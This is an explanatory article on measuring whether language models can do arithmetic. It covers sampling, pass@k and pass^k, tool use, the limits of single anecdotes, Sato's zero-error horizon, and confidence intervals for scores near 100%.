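# How to test whether a language model can do arithmetic: sample sizes, tool use and anecdotal evidence

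## What it means to say that a model can do arithmetic

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words or digits, it produces the next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them for invoices, homework and spreadsheets, where one wrong digit can spoil the result. People reach opposite conclusions about whether the models can do arithmetic, even though a calculator can check each answer. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "can" and partly because they sometimes test different systems.

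In February 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued at length about whether language models can do arithmetic. The thread, T-A's *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), took its name from a survey in which Song, Han and Goodman (2026) wrote that models quickly fail at arithmetic, especially multiplication, as the numbers grow. A commenter called simianwords thought this was plainly wrong and posted two ChatGPT conversations that, by the commenter's account, got 20-digit multiplications right. The prompt told ChatGPT not to use tools, and to write "I USED A TOOL" if it did. Another commenter, chickenimprint, replied that most chatbots just run Python code in the background, and asked for one model that demonstrably gets arithmetic right without outside help.

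To make the point, chickenimprint asked Mistral, a chatbot that lets the user switch tools off, to multiply 63,157,997,633 by 6,311,490,009. The right answer is 398,621,071,049,125,148,697. With tools off, Mistral gave 3,965,689,999,999,999,999,999, about ten times too large, and then restated it as 3.966 × 10²⁴, a thousand times larger still. chickenimprint also posted a run with tools on, in which the chatbot's visible working included a short Python program and the answer was correct. simianwords replied that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, could do this product and much harder ones without tools, but never posted an attempt at it. Instead, simianwords cited OpenAI's documentation, according to which GPT-5 Pro does not support the code interpreter (the tool that runs Python) for programmers who connect to it directly.

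None of this evidence could settle the matter. Mistral failed at one problem in one attempt, which doesn't rule out that some other model could meet the challenge to name a single capable one. Mistral's reply also gives the second number as 63,114,90,009, with a comma out of place, and chickenimprint did not post the prompt, so nobody else can tell whether the error was in the prompt or only in the output. A model that treated those digits as an eleven-digit number would get an answer about ten times too high, and Mistral's answer was too high by roughly that factor. The run with tools shows only that Python multiplies correctly. In the ChatGPT conversations, the model was asked to avoid tools but may not have complied, so the instruction doesn't prove that no tool ran.

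The two camps were also talking about different things. A model is the trained network by itself. A product such as ChatGPT combines a model with hidden instructions, tools, and software that may choose among several models. Programmers can bypass much of this through an API, an interface that lets them pick the model and list the tools it may call. A commenter called rybosworld insisted that GPT models always have Python, and offered a description of ChatGPT as evidence. The documentation that simianwords cited was about the API, so both could be right.

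One commenter suspected that a company might quietly detect sums inside its service and pass them to an ordinary program, but nobody in T-A's thread had evidence of this. Something similar is technically possible. *IGC* (2025) built a calculator into the network of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which then did arithmetic almost perfectly without calling an outside program. Whether that counts as a model doing arithmetic depends partly on definitions. In this report, a tool is an outside program that the model calls and whose result it reads back, so a built-in calculator counts as part of the model.

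### How a model writes a number

Models read and write text in units called tokens, and a long number usually takes several. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5's software splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end. For example, 63157997633, typed without commas, becomes 631, 579, 976 and 33. Other models, apparently including Google's Gemini 2.5, take digits one at a time.

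The model also writes its answer from the left. Under GPT-5's scheme the product above takes seven tokens, and the model must write 398 before any of the digits to its right. This order is awkward for arithmetic because the method that children learn starts with the last digit and passes carries leftward, so a carry from the far right can change digits near the front. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) traced addition errors to this mismatch, in which the model writes a digit before it reaches the carry that should have changed it.

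At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the surrounding software picks one. Some settings always pick the most probable token, but the software commonly uses sampling, which draws a token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. Suppose the correct answer begins with the token 398, and the model gives that token a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% over 397, 399 and the rest. With sampling, about one run in ten then starts with a wrong token, and the model continues from that token. Sampling can also pick a wrong token in any steps the model writes before its answer, which can spoil the result unless a later line corrects the error.

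Two people can therefore type the same sum into the same model and get different answers, even if neither makes a mistake. A tester wants to know how likely the model is to answer correctly, and one reply is only one sample.

### Four meanings of "can"

When a model is given one problem, asked in one fixed way, each attempt has some chance p of giving exactly the right number. "The model can do this problem" might mean that it is right at least once in a few tries, usually right, or right every time. A further claim, about a whole family of problems, is that the model is right for numbers up to some size.

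"Usually right" is the simplest sense to measure. Accuracy is the share of attempts that give exactly the right number, and over repeated attempts at a single problem it estimates p.

For "at least once" researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For "every time" there is pass^k, read "pass hat k", which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced as the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent,

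pass^k = p^k.

If a model gets a problem right 90% of the time and attempts it four times, the chance that all four attempts fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001, so pass@4 is 99.99%. The chance that all four succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so pass^4 is 65.6%. Both figures are accurate, so an enthusiast could report the first and a sceptic the second.

The right measure depends on how the answers will be used. Yao and colleagues note that pass@k suits tasks such as writing code, where automatic tests can pick the working program out of several candidates. This rarely applies to arithmetic, because someone who could pick the right product out of four candidates would normally have a calculator and not need the model. pass@k is still useful in research. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a large gap between pass@k and single-attempt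 accuracy points to answers that a model can produce, but not consistently. pass^k is more relevant to anyone who plans to rely on the answers.

A tester never sees p itself, only a count of right answers. If c of n attempts at a problem were right, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by asking what share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from those n, contain nothing but right answers:

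C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With nine right out of ten and k = 4, that is 126/210, or 60%. The matching estimate of pass@4 is 100%, since any four of those ten attempts include at least three right ones. Neither figure equals the true value for a model with p = 0.9, and ten attempts are too few to expect that. (Confidence intervals, which put a range around such estimates, come later.) The extremes mislead most. Ten right out of ten gives an estimate of 100% for everything, yet a model that errs one time in twenty would manage that in about 60% of trials.

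An average score over many problems can hide how the errors are distributed. A model that scores 90% over a large set might have a 90% chance of solving each problem, in which case its pass^4 averaged over the set is 65.6%. It might instead always get nine problems in ten right and always get the tenth wrong. Its pass^4 and pass@4 would then both be 90%, because asking again changes nothing. Real results seem to lie between these two cases. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on simulated customer-service tasks in a shop. It completed about 61% of them on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, eight successes in a row would have happened only about 2% of the time, so the model was evidently much more likely to complete some tasks than others.

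A claim that a model is right "up to some size" needs an accuracy attached, as in "at least 99% right on sums of up to 12 digits", and someone has to have checked the shorter lengths as well as the longest. Bie and colleagues tested several well-known models on addition, the easiest case, using 100 random pairs of numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model that had no code interpreter, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. But accuracy did not fall steadily with length. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which is when the digits divide evenly into its tokens, so it could be more reliable on a longer sum than on a slightly shorter one.

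### Three test conditions

How often a model is right also depends on what it may do before it answers. There are three conditions worth keeping apart.

In the direct-answer condition, the model gives the result without first writing any steps, visible or hidden. This tests what the network can work out internally while producing the digits. The result matters to researchers who study how networks represent numbers. It also matters to anyone who has a model write reports, because a sentence such as "the three offices spent 48,212 euros in total" often contains a sum that nobody asked the model to work through. An instruction in the prompt may not be enough to create this condition. Bie and colleagues ended their prompts with "Write just the answer", which limits the visible output, but a model trained to reason first may still write hidden steps.

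With written working allowed, the model can write down partial products and carries and read them back, much as a pupil does on paper. This condition tests whether it can follow a procedure to the end, so it is the one to use for deciding whether models really do arithmetic or only produce plausible digits. simianwords was arguing about this condition, and pointed to the visible steps in the ChatGPT conversations as well as the answers. Song and colleagues based their passage on arithmetic mostly on studies from 2023 and 2024, and one commenter objected that these came before models that reason at length. Some of the disagreement therefore came from discussing different conditions and generations of model.

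Writing out steps helps some models more than others. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on additions of two, four and six digits, asking once for the answer only and once for steps first. On the 291 problems where the finished model completed both replies, asking for steps raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. Two versions saved earlier in its training showed no statistically significant gain. The finished model often failed to stop writing on six-digit sums. Dalton compared only completed replies, so the 6.2-point gain probably overstates the benefit a little, since a user who never receives an answer would count that as a failure.

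The third condition allows tools. It measures whether the model uses the calculator when it should, enters the right problem and copies the result correctly. This condition matters most to an accountant choosing software or a company that will answer for its chatbot's figures, because it matches how the model will run in practice. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better than the models without it, usually by running a short Python program, but it still made mistakes when it skipped the program or miscopied the output. The condition cannot show how the model would do alone, which is what chickenimprint's challenge was about.

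A test can show that a claim about a model's arithmetic is false only if the claim specifies the model, the conditions, the kind and size of problem, and how often the answer must be right. For example, simianwords could have claimed that GPT-5 Pro, used through the API without tools and allowed to write out its working, correctly multiplies an eleven-digit number by a ten-digit number at least 99% of the time.

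### How strict the standard should be

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, is a well-known defender of the view that a model must always be right to count as able to do arithmetic. In October 2023, someone on X told him that models can multiply and sent him a paper titled "GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator". Marcus (2023), in *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM*, replied that they can multiply in the sense that he can shoot free throws in professional basketball, where he would occasionally make one. He wrote that a 70% success rate would be great for free throws but is terrible for multiplication, where 47,323 × 19,223 is always 909,690,029 and a close answer is still wrong.

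The paper's own figures supported his argument. Its model, MathGLM, had two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and had trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got 85.16% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5.43% for ChatGPT at the time. A pocket calculator would have scored 100%. His case is stronger still when a task requires several calculations. If an invoice had ten such multiplications, each with an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole invoice would be correct about one time in five. At 70%, it would be correct about one time in 35.

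Marcus's second conclusion is weaker. MathGLM's accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and he took this to show that such a model never learns a real procedure for multiplying and only generalises from similar examples. That may have been true of MathGLM, but falling accuracy does not prove it, because a correct procedure with occasional slips also fails more often when it has more steps. Bie and colleagues found that some models' carrying errors in long addition look much like this. The errors cluster on borderline columns, where the digits add up to 9 or 10 and it is easy to carry wrongly, and each one seems to add its own small risk of error. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a model that slipped on one in a hundred of them would still get nearly a fifth of its 100-digit sums wrong.

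Marcus's figures are also out of date. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal online test, gives models seven multiplications, five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to a product of two nine-digit numbers. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right. Seven problems are far too few to establish a rate, but a model of the kind Marcus described in 2023 would have had almost no chance of getting every attempt right. His standard holds up better than his forecast that models on their own would not improve, because a product used in a tax return has to be right no matter who or what calculated it.

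The usual reply is that people fail this standard too. In T-A's thread, a commenter who claimed to have been able to do basic arithmetic since about first grade was asked to multiply 13,584,638,263,947,303 by 259,472,845,392,638 mentally. The commenter replied that it would be easy with pen and paper. Another user objected that human failings were irrelevant because the topic was what models can do. Marcus would presumably agree. He wrote, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that he wants machines to overcome human weaknesses and has no interest in a general AI that can't do arithmetic.

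The comparison with people helps in choosing the test condition. A bookkeeper who needs paper to multiply eleven-digit numbers can still multiply, and so can a model that fails when it must answer at once but succeeds when it may write out its steps. If the final answer is wrong after the steps are written out, it counts as an error for either of them. A code interpreter is more like a calculator than like paper, although one commenter suggested that it is just scratch space for the model. Paper only holds the digits while the bookkeeper multiplies, whereas a code interpreter does the multiplication itself, so a correct answer obtained with one shows only that the model can use the interpreter.

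## What a single prompt can and cannot show

Most people who test a model's arithmetic type in one problem and check the answer. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of that result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose a model gets either 90% or 50% of some kind of problem right, and a tester tries one such problem, picked at random, to help find out which. A correct answer has a probability of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so it favours the first by 1.8 to 1. A wrong answer has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, so it favours the second by 5 to 1. It would therefore take three correct answers to outweigh one wrong answer. A tester who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should give the 90% hypothesis a probability of about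 64% after one correct answer, or 17% after one wrong answer.

These ratios depend on which hypotheses are compared. If one model is right 99.9% of the time and another is right 99% of the time, a success favours the better model by only 1.009 to 1. The ratio rises to 90 to 1 if the models are right 90% and 1% of the time. One prompt can therefore separate a capable model from one that is almost always wrong, but a success provides very little evidence about whether a model is reliable enough for an invoice.

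In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model once, and then ten more times, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. This is not an arithmetic question, but the results show how well one reply predicts later ones. The 11 models that were right the first time got 75% of their later runs right, and the 42 that were wrong got 6%. The first reply was therefore informative overall, but it was badly misleading for some models. Sonar was right the first time and then wrong ten times in a row, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right in six of ten runs.

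### What one answer can settle

One failure refutes the claim that a model is always right, no matter how many times it succeeds afterwards. This holds only if the model received the intended problem, its answer was marked correctly, and the claim covered the conditions of the test. In the Hacker News dispute, the misplaced comma in Mistral's reply made it unclear whether the model had received the intended problem.

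A single correct answer can refute the claim that a model only guesses. The product of two ten-digit numbers has 19 or 20 digits. A model might get the first few by rounding and the last few by multiplying only the last few digits of each number. Even if it got eight digits this way, it would have to guess at least eleven more, and the chance of guessing eleven digits correctly is one in 100 billion. The model is also very unlikely to have memorized the answer if the tester drew both numbers at random, because there are about 40 billion billion such pairs. An exact answer therefore means that something in the system multiplied the numbers. That could still have been a hidden code interpreter, which would produce the same digits, and one answer doesn't show how often the system would succeed again.

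A correct answer to an easier question does less to rule out memory or luck. A model can answer 12 × 12 from memory, and random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right on average. A single correct reply to Wunderlich's question was weaker evidence than a single correct 20-digit product would be, partly because his question had only two possible answers.

### Failures and successes that people choose to post

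All of these ratios assume that the tester would have reported the result either way, which people on social media mostly don't do. If 10,000 people each try one problem on a model that is 99.9% accurate, about ten will see it fail. If those ten post screenshots and the other 9,990 post nothing, everybody else sees ten failures and no successes.

A reader who sees one of the screenshots learns only that the model failed for somebody. If 10,000 people try, the chance of at least one failure is 99.995% for the model that is 99.9% accurate and almost 100% for a model that is right half the time. The likelihood ratio between them is almost exactly 1 to 1, so even a genuine screenshot gives the reader almost no help in telling the two models apart. Counting screenshots would help only if the reader also knew how many people had tried and how many of them post what they find.

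The same arithmetic explains how a careful test can miss a failure that users see. An error that occurs once in a million requests would occur about a thousand times in a billion, but a tester with a few hundred prompts would almost certainly never see it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for dangerous replies. It estimates how likely individual prompts are to produce such a reply, and uses the highest of those probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many prompts.

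Selective reporting can also make models look better than they are. The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that a person or company whose AI tool makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to say so, and that a reported failure is less likely to spread than a success. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes how the model helped to solve one of the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. In a database of AI attempts at these questions, the success rate was then only one or two per cent. At that rate, 500 attempts would produce five to ten successes to announce. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao again described scattered successes among a large number of unreported failures.

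For an open problem, the success rate may not matter much, since a correct proof is still correct after 99 failed attempts. A demonstration of multiplication is different, because people watch it to judge how the model will do on other problems, not to learn that particular product. If a model is right 20% of the time, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one correct answer to post. Posting only that answer amounts to reporting pass@10, which measures whether any of ten attempts succeeded, but most viewers will take it for accuracy.

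### An easy problem that ChatGPT got wrong

*ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026) is a more careful anecdote than most. It appeared in February 2026 on Computational Complexity, a blog that the computer scientists Bill Gasarch and Lance Fortnow write together. Gasarch had solved a puzzle by hand. The letters A to E stand for digits, and

ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320.

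Gasarch assumed that A was nonzero and that two letters could stand for the same digit, and found seven solutions: 14754, 15078, 15080, 15104, 20078, 20080 and 20104. Gasarch then asked the free version of ChatGPT for all the solutions, to check whether the handwritten list was missing any. ChatGPT missed some of the seven.

This refutes any claim that ChatGPT always gets easy problems right. It also shows that the version Gasarch used could take a sensible approach and still overlook cases. Gasarch said that the method was right and that a student would have earned a lot of partial credit. Gasarch published the whole exchange, so readers could check the failure.

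The post is poor evidence about ChatGPT in February 2026. Fortnow commented that Gasarch had first raised the problem in November, and suggested that waiting three months to post about what ChatGPT can't do was unwise. Another commenter reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers, got the problem right. Gasarch then asked the free version what it was and got the answer GPT-5.2. He guessed that the failure had come from GPT-5.1, but nobody had recorded the version at the time.

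The successes people reported in reply also have problems. The paid version Fortnow used found all seven solutions by writing a program to try every possibility, which shows that it could program the search. Fortnow then asked it to solve the puzzle logically and reported that it did fine. But the puzzle had been on LinkedIn for three months by then, and another commenter wondered whether the model had picked up a solution from the web. These successes were also single trials, and Fortnow and the commenter reported them in response to a failure.

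We also can't tell from the exchange why ChatGPT failed. Gasarch offered several guesses, including that the problem was new to the web and that the free version was weaker than the systems that had made the news. A single failure is consistent with all of them, so choosing between them would take further trials that changed one thing at a time, such as giving the same puzzle to the free version and a stronger one, or giving several new puzzles to one version.

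The wording of a puzzle like this also affects which answers are correct. In most letter puzzles, different letters must stand for different digits. Under that rule, with A still nonzero, the only solution is 15078. Gasarch later added a note that repeated digits were allowed. If A may be zero and digits may repeat, there is an eighth solution, 09754.

### The zero-error horizon

Ryoma Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, makes the strongest case for taking single failures seriously. Sato, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, proposes a measure called the zero-error horizon. It is the largest size n for which a model gets every problem up to that size right. If Tₙ is the set of all problems of size n or less, and C is the set of problems that the model answers correctly, then

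zero-error horizon = max {n : Tₙ ⊆ C}.

By definition, the model gets at least one problem of size n + 1 wrong. Sato calls such a problem a limiter.

For multiplication, the size of a problem is its larger operand, so 127 × 82 has size 127. The basic procedure starts with 1 × 1, then tests the three products of size 2, the five of size 3, and so on. It covers every pair in both orders and stops at the first size where the model makes an error.

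GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126, meaning it got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. It then answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, where the correct answer is 10,414. The prompt was "Answer with only the integer." followed by "127*82=". The same procedure produced the failure in Sato's title. When asked whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even or odd number of ones, GPT-5.2 was right for every string of up to four characters but wrong for 11000.

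Checking every problem soon takes a lot of computation. Covering every pair of numbers up to 9,999 would require almost 100 million multiplications. With an open model, a tester can see the probability of each possible next token, so Sato gives the model the whole correct equation at once and checks whether it gave each digit of the answer the highest probability. If the model might have written the right answer in another form, such as with a comma, Sato lets it generate the answer normally. Together with other shortcuts, this made the search up to about ten times faster, but Sato accepts that it cannot keep up as models improve and the number of problems grows rapidly.

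A single failure is decisive here because the claim is about every problem up to a given size. Once GPT-5.2 gets 127 × 82 wrong under the stated conditions, its horizon under those conditions cannot be 127 or more. Sato also published the commands so that readers could try them. Unlike a screenshot, the search follows a fixed order and reports the successes along the way, so a reader knows that 15,876 right answers came before the failure. A model that made random errors on one product in a thousand would have had about one chance in eight million of getting that far.

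Sato argues that a random sample can miss this sort of isolated failure, and that ordinary accuracy depends too much on the range the tester chooses. For example, two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, did almost equally well on products up to 20 × 20, although one had ten times as many parameters as the other. On products up to 99 × 99, the smaller one made nearly five times as many errors. Their horizons, 22 and 42, also differ, and the tester doesn't have to choose a range to calculate them.

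### What the horizon leaves out

The horizon doesn't measure how often a model gets larger problems wrong. There are 253 products of size 127, and GPT-5.2's horizon would be 126 whether it got one or all of them wrong. Sato advises caution with three-digit multiplication, and imagines an AI losing a fortune in a financial transaction by getting 127 × 82 wrong. Caution is reasonable, but estimating the likelihood of such a loss would require measuring how often the model gets three-digit products wrong.

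Sato measured Qwen2.5's horizon with five different prompt wordings. The results show how much the horizon depends on the prompt and how far it can diverge from accuracy.

| Qwen2.5 model (billions of parameters) | Horizon, original prompt | Lowest and highest horizon, five prompts | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0–10 | 55.0% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 10–20 | 75.9% |
| 3 | 15 | 9–15 | 79.3% |
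| 7 | 22 | 21–22 | 93.2% |
| 14 | 26 | 26–43 | 97.1% |
| 32 | 33 | 33–46 | 98.6% |
| 72 | 42 | 40–45 | 98.6% |

The two largest models made 140 and 141 errors in 9,801 products, yet their horizons with the original prompt were 33 and 42. The 3-billion model was more accurate than the 1.5-billion model but had a lower horizon. Sato acknowledges this instability, noting that a model's horizon would drop from 100 to 9 if a slightly altered version made one mistake on a problem of size 10. Sato considers this sensitivity an advantage for a safety alarm, but it is a serious drawback for comparing two models, since one chance error can determine which ranks higher.

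A change of wording can have the same effect. With the original prompt, the 72-billion-parameter model led the 14-billion-parameter model by 42 to 26. When Sato instead told the models "You are a calculator. Output only the result." and asked them to compute each product, the larger model scored 40 and the smaller one 41. Sato recommends trying several prompts and using the lowest result when safety matters.

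The horizon also assumes fixed decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains that programmers can adjust temperature, the setting that controls randomness, only when the model's reasoning effort is "none", which is the default. Sato's multiplication result therefore almost certainly belongs to the direct-answer condition. Sato himself calls it mental arithmetic, and it gives no horizon for GPT-5.2 with written working.

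A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting for fixed decoding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that this happens with commercial APIs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such differences to details like the number of graphics chips and how many requests they process together. These details change tiny rounding errors, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can decide which one the model picks.

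*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) repeatedly measured the length at which models stopped counting correctly. Rescans of only the region around the limit usually varied by a few per cent. When scans started from short lengths, as in Sato's procedure, the spread was 5% in one model and 12% in another, and a single scan could land 20 to 30% away from the rest. Multiplication may behave differently, but a horizon from one pass through a commercial API could plausibly shift in a similar way. Repeating the failed problem would at least show whether the error was a fluke.

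### The objection that products have tools

Readers who tried Sato's examples got conflicting results. In daigoba66's *The case for zero-error horizons in trustworthy LLMs*, a Hacker News thread about the paper, a commenter called kenjackson wrote that such examples always worked when tested. Another, revachol, had just asked ChatGPT whether a string of brackets was balanced and received a wrong answer. Both had used ChatGPT's automatic setting for how much to reason. When kenjackson turned off automatic switching to thinking mode, ChatGPT got the question wrong there too. It had probably been handling their similar questions in different ways.

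With more thinking, revachol's ChatGPT wrote a Python program and got the brackets right. Several commenters thought this answered Sato, since the products people use have tools. One of them, azakai, thought it interesting to measure the network alone but argued that users care whether the result is right, not whether it came from the network or Python.

In the paper, Sato accepts that a system with a calculator might have an infinite horizon. Sato leaves tools out mainly to learn what the model itself can do, but also because tools don't remove every error. A model may skip the calculator for a small product and get it wrong, or it may mishandle the calculator's result. Sato adds that systems without tools are simpler to maintain, so some developers will prefer them.

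Bie and colleagues saw both kinds of error when they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, so Sato's worry is realistic. But Sato did not measure how often GPT-5.2 makes these errors when it has a calculator. The mistake on 127 × 82 is good evidence for a developer who plans to call the model without tools or reasoning, but not for someone choosing a chatbot that normally runs Python.

### Turning an anecdote into a test

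Anecdotes are often most useful as a reason to test something. When GPT-5 came out, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout is not going smoothly* reported on users' screenshots of the model failing at simple mathematics. The United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a similar trial in a Microsoft product. Asked to solve 10.9 = x + 10.11, GPT-5 gave −0.21 in one mode and a different result in another. The right answer is 0.79. OpenAI's chief executive had credited the model with PhD-level intelligence, and the writer offered the trial as a more grounded view.

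*Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, began with a screenshot of a near-identical problem, 5.9 = x + 5.11. Another user ran the problem 50 times on each of four models. The chat version of GPT-5 got it right 4 times (8%), the main GPT-5 model with minimal reasoning 47 times (94%), and two smaller versions all 50 times. The original complaint was justified, but only for one of several models sold under the name GPT-5. At these rates, the chat version is about 15 times as likely as the main model to give a wrong answer, so even a single wrong answer is evidence that the chat version produced it.

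The same user also reported that, in the repeats, the chat version was right about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line and about 10% of the time when the same text was spread over three, a difference no single screenshot could have shown. Another user found that it got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. This suggests that the model had trouble with decimals of unequal length, which a tester could check with a few dozen new pairs of numbers. Humanity's First Exam, a set of test problems, also grew out of viral failures.

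An anecdote is much easier to follow up if the person who posts it includes the exact prompt, the full reply, the date, the model and its settings, and whether tools were available. The number of attempts matters just as much. Unlike a screenshot of the failure alone, "it failed once in 40 tries" gives readers a starting estimate of the failure rate.

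## How many problems and how many repeats

A model that fails one of 40 problems has an estimated accuracy of 97.5%. On another 40 problems, it might fail three times or not at all. The size of this variation depends mainly on the number of problems, and it is simple to calculate if the tester draws every problem at random and asks it once.

### The standard error of a score

Give each right answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer a score of 0. If the model's true accuracy on this kind of problem is p, its average score is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above that average and turns up with probability p, while a wrong answer lies p below it and turns up with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

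p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent answers add up. Dividing the total score by n to get an accuracy divides its variance by n², so the observed accuracy has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, which measures how far an observed accuracy typically falls from the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Testers don't know p, so they usually substitute the observed accuracy. For 90 right answers out of 100, the standard error is 3 percentage points. With 400 problems and the same accuracy, it would be 1.5 points, since halving the standard error takes four times as many problems.

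By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), in which 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the mean. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 90 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 84.1% to 95.9%. If a tester repeated the whole test many times with new problems, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

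*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary set, because testers usually care about a skill rather than those particular questions. He also asks researchers to report the standard error and the number of questions beside every score, which most don't do.

### Scores near 100%

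Arithmetic tests often produce scores close to 100%, where the usual confidence interval is unreliable. For 39 right answers out of 40, it runs from 92.7% to 102.3%. For 40 out of 40, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, even though 40 right answers can't prove that a model never makes a mistake.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests with known true accuracy to measure how often the usual 95% confidence interval contains that accuracy. The tests had between 3 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

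That figure averages over models of every accuracy from 0 to 100%, and the usual method does much worse near either end of that range. A model that is 99% accurate has a 37% chance of getting 100 problems in a row right. When that happens, the interval shrinks to 100% and misses the true value, so the method produces a correct interval in only about 63% of tests.

The Wilson interval corrects this by changing which accuracy goes into the standard error. Instead of using the observed accuracy p̂, it considers every possible true accuracy p, works out the standard error for that p, and keeps p if p̂ lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

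(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 39 out of 40, this gives 87.1% to 99.6%. For 40 out of 40, it gives 91.2% to 100%.

The exact interval, which statisticians also call the Clopper-Pearson interval, does without the normal curve and uses the binomial probabilities themselves. If the model got c of n problems right, the lower end is the accuracy L at which it would have had only a 2.5% chance of doing at least that well:

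Σ C(n, j) Lʲ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summing from j = c to n.

The upper end of the exact interval is the accuracy at which the model would have had a 2.5% chance of scoring as low as it did or lower, or 100% if it made no errors. For 39 correct answers out of 40, the interval runs from 86.8% to 99.9%.

An exact 95% interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is. It usually does so more often, so it is wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. After a perfect score, their standard Bayesian interval oddly excludes 100%. For 40 out of 40, it stops at 99.9%.

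When the model that is 99% accurate is tested on 100 problems, the Wilson interval contains the true accuracy about 92% of the time and the exact interval about 98%. The Wilson interval is fine for routine reporting, but someone who wants to promise a minimum accuracy near 100% would be safer with the exact one. SciPy, a free Python library, computes both in a line or two of code.

Miller and Bowyer's group both want error bars on every score, and both object to treating related questions as independent. Miller justifies the normal method for tests with many questions, and Bowyer's group accepts that it works well when there are thousands. They disagree about small tests. Miller makes the method the general default and sets no minimum number of questions, whereas Bowyer's group would not rely on it below a few hundred. The group gives no exact threshold because the right one varies from case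 to case. The group also found that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test's own results, did poorly in small tests.

For arithmetic, Bowyer's group gives the better advice, because a person testing a chatbot will probably have dozens or hundreds of problems rather than thousands, and a good model will get nearly all of them right.

### Perfect scores and the rule of three

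When a model makes no errors, there is an easy way to find how high its error rate could still be. If the error rate is e, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher error rate would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. This is the rule of three: no errors in n independent trials puts the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

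The table gives the lowest accuracy that remains plausible after a perfect score.

| Problems, all right | Rule of three | Exact, one-sided | Exact, two-sided | Wilson, two-sided |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | no limit | 5.0% | 2.5% | 20.7% |
| 7 | 57.1% | 65.2% | 59.0% | 64.6% |
| 35 | 91.4% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| 3,000 | 99.90% | 99.90% | 99.88% | 99.87% |

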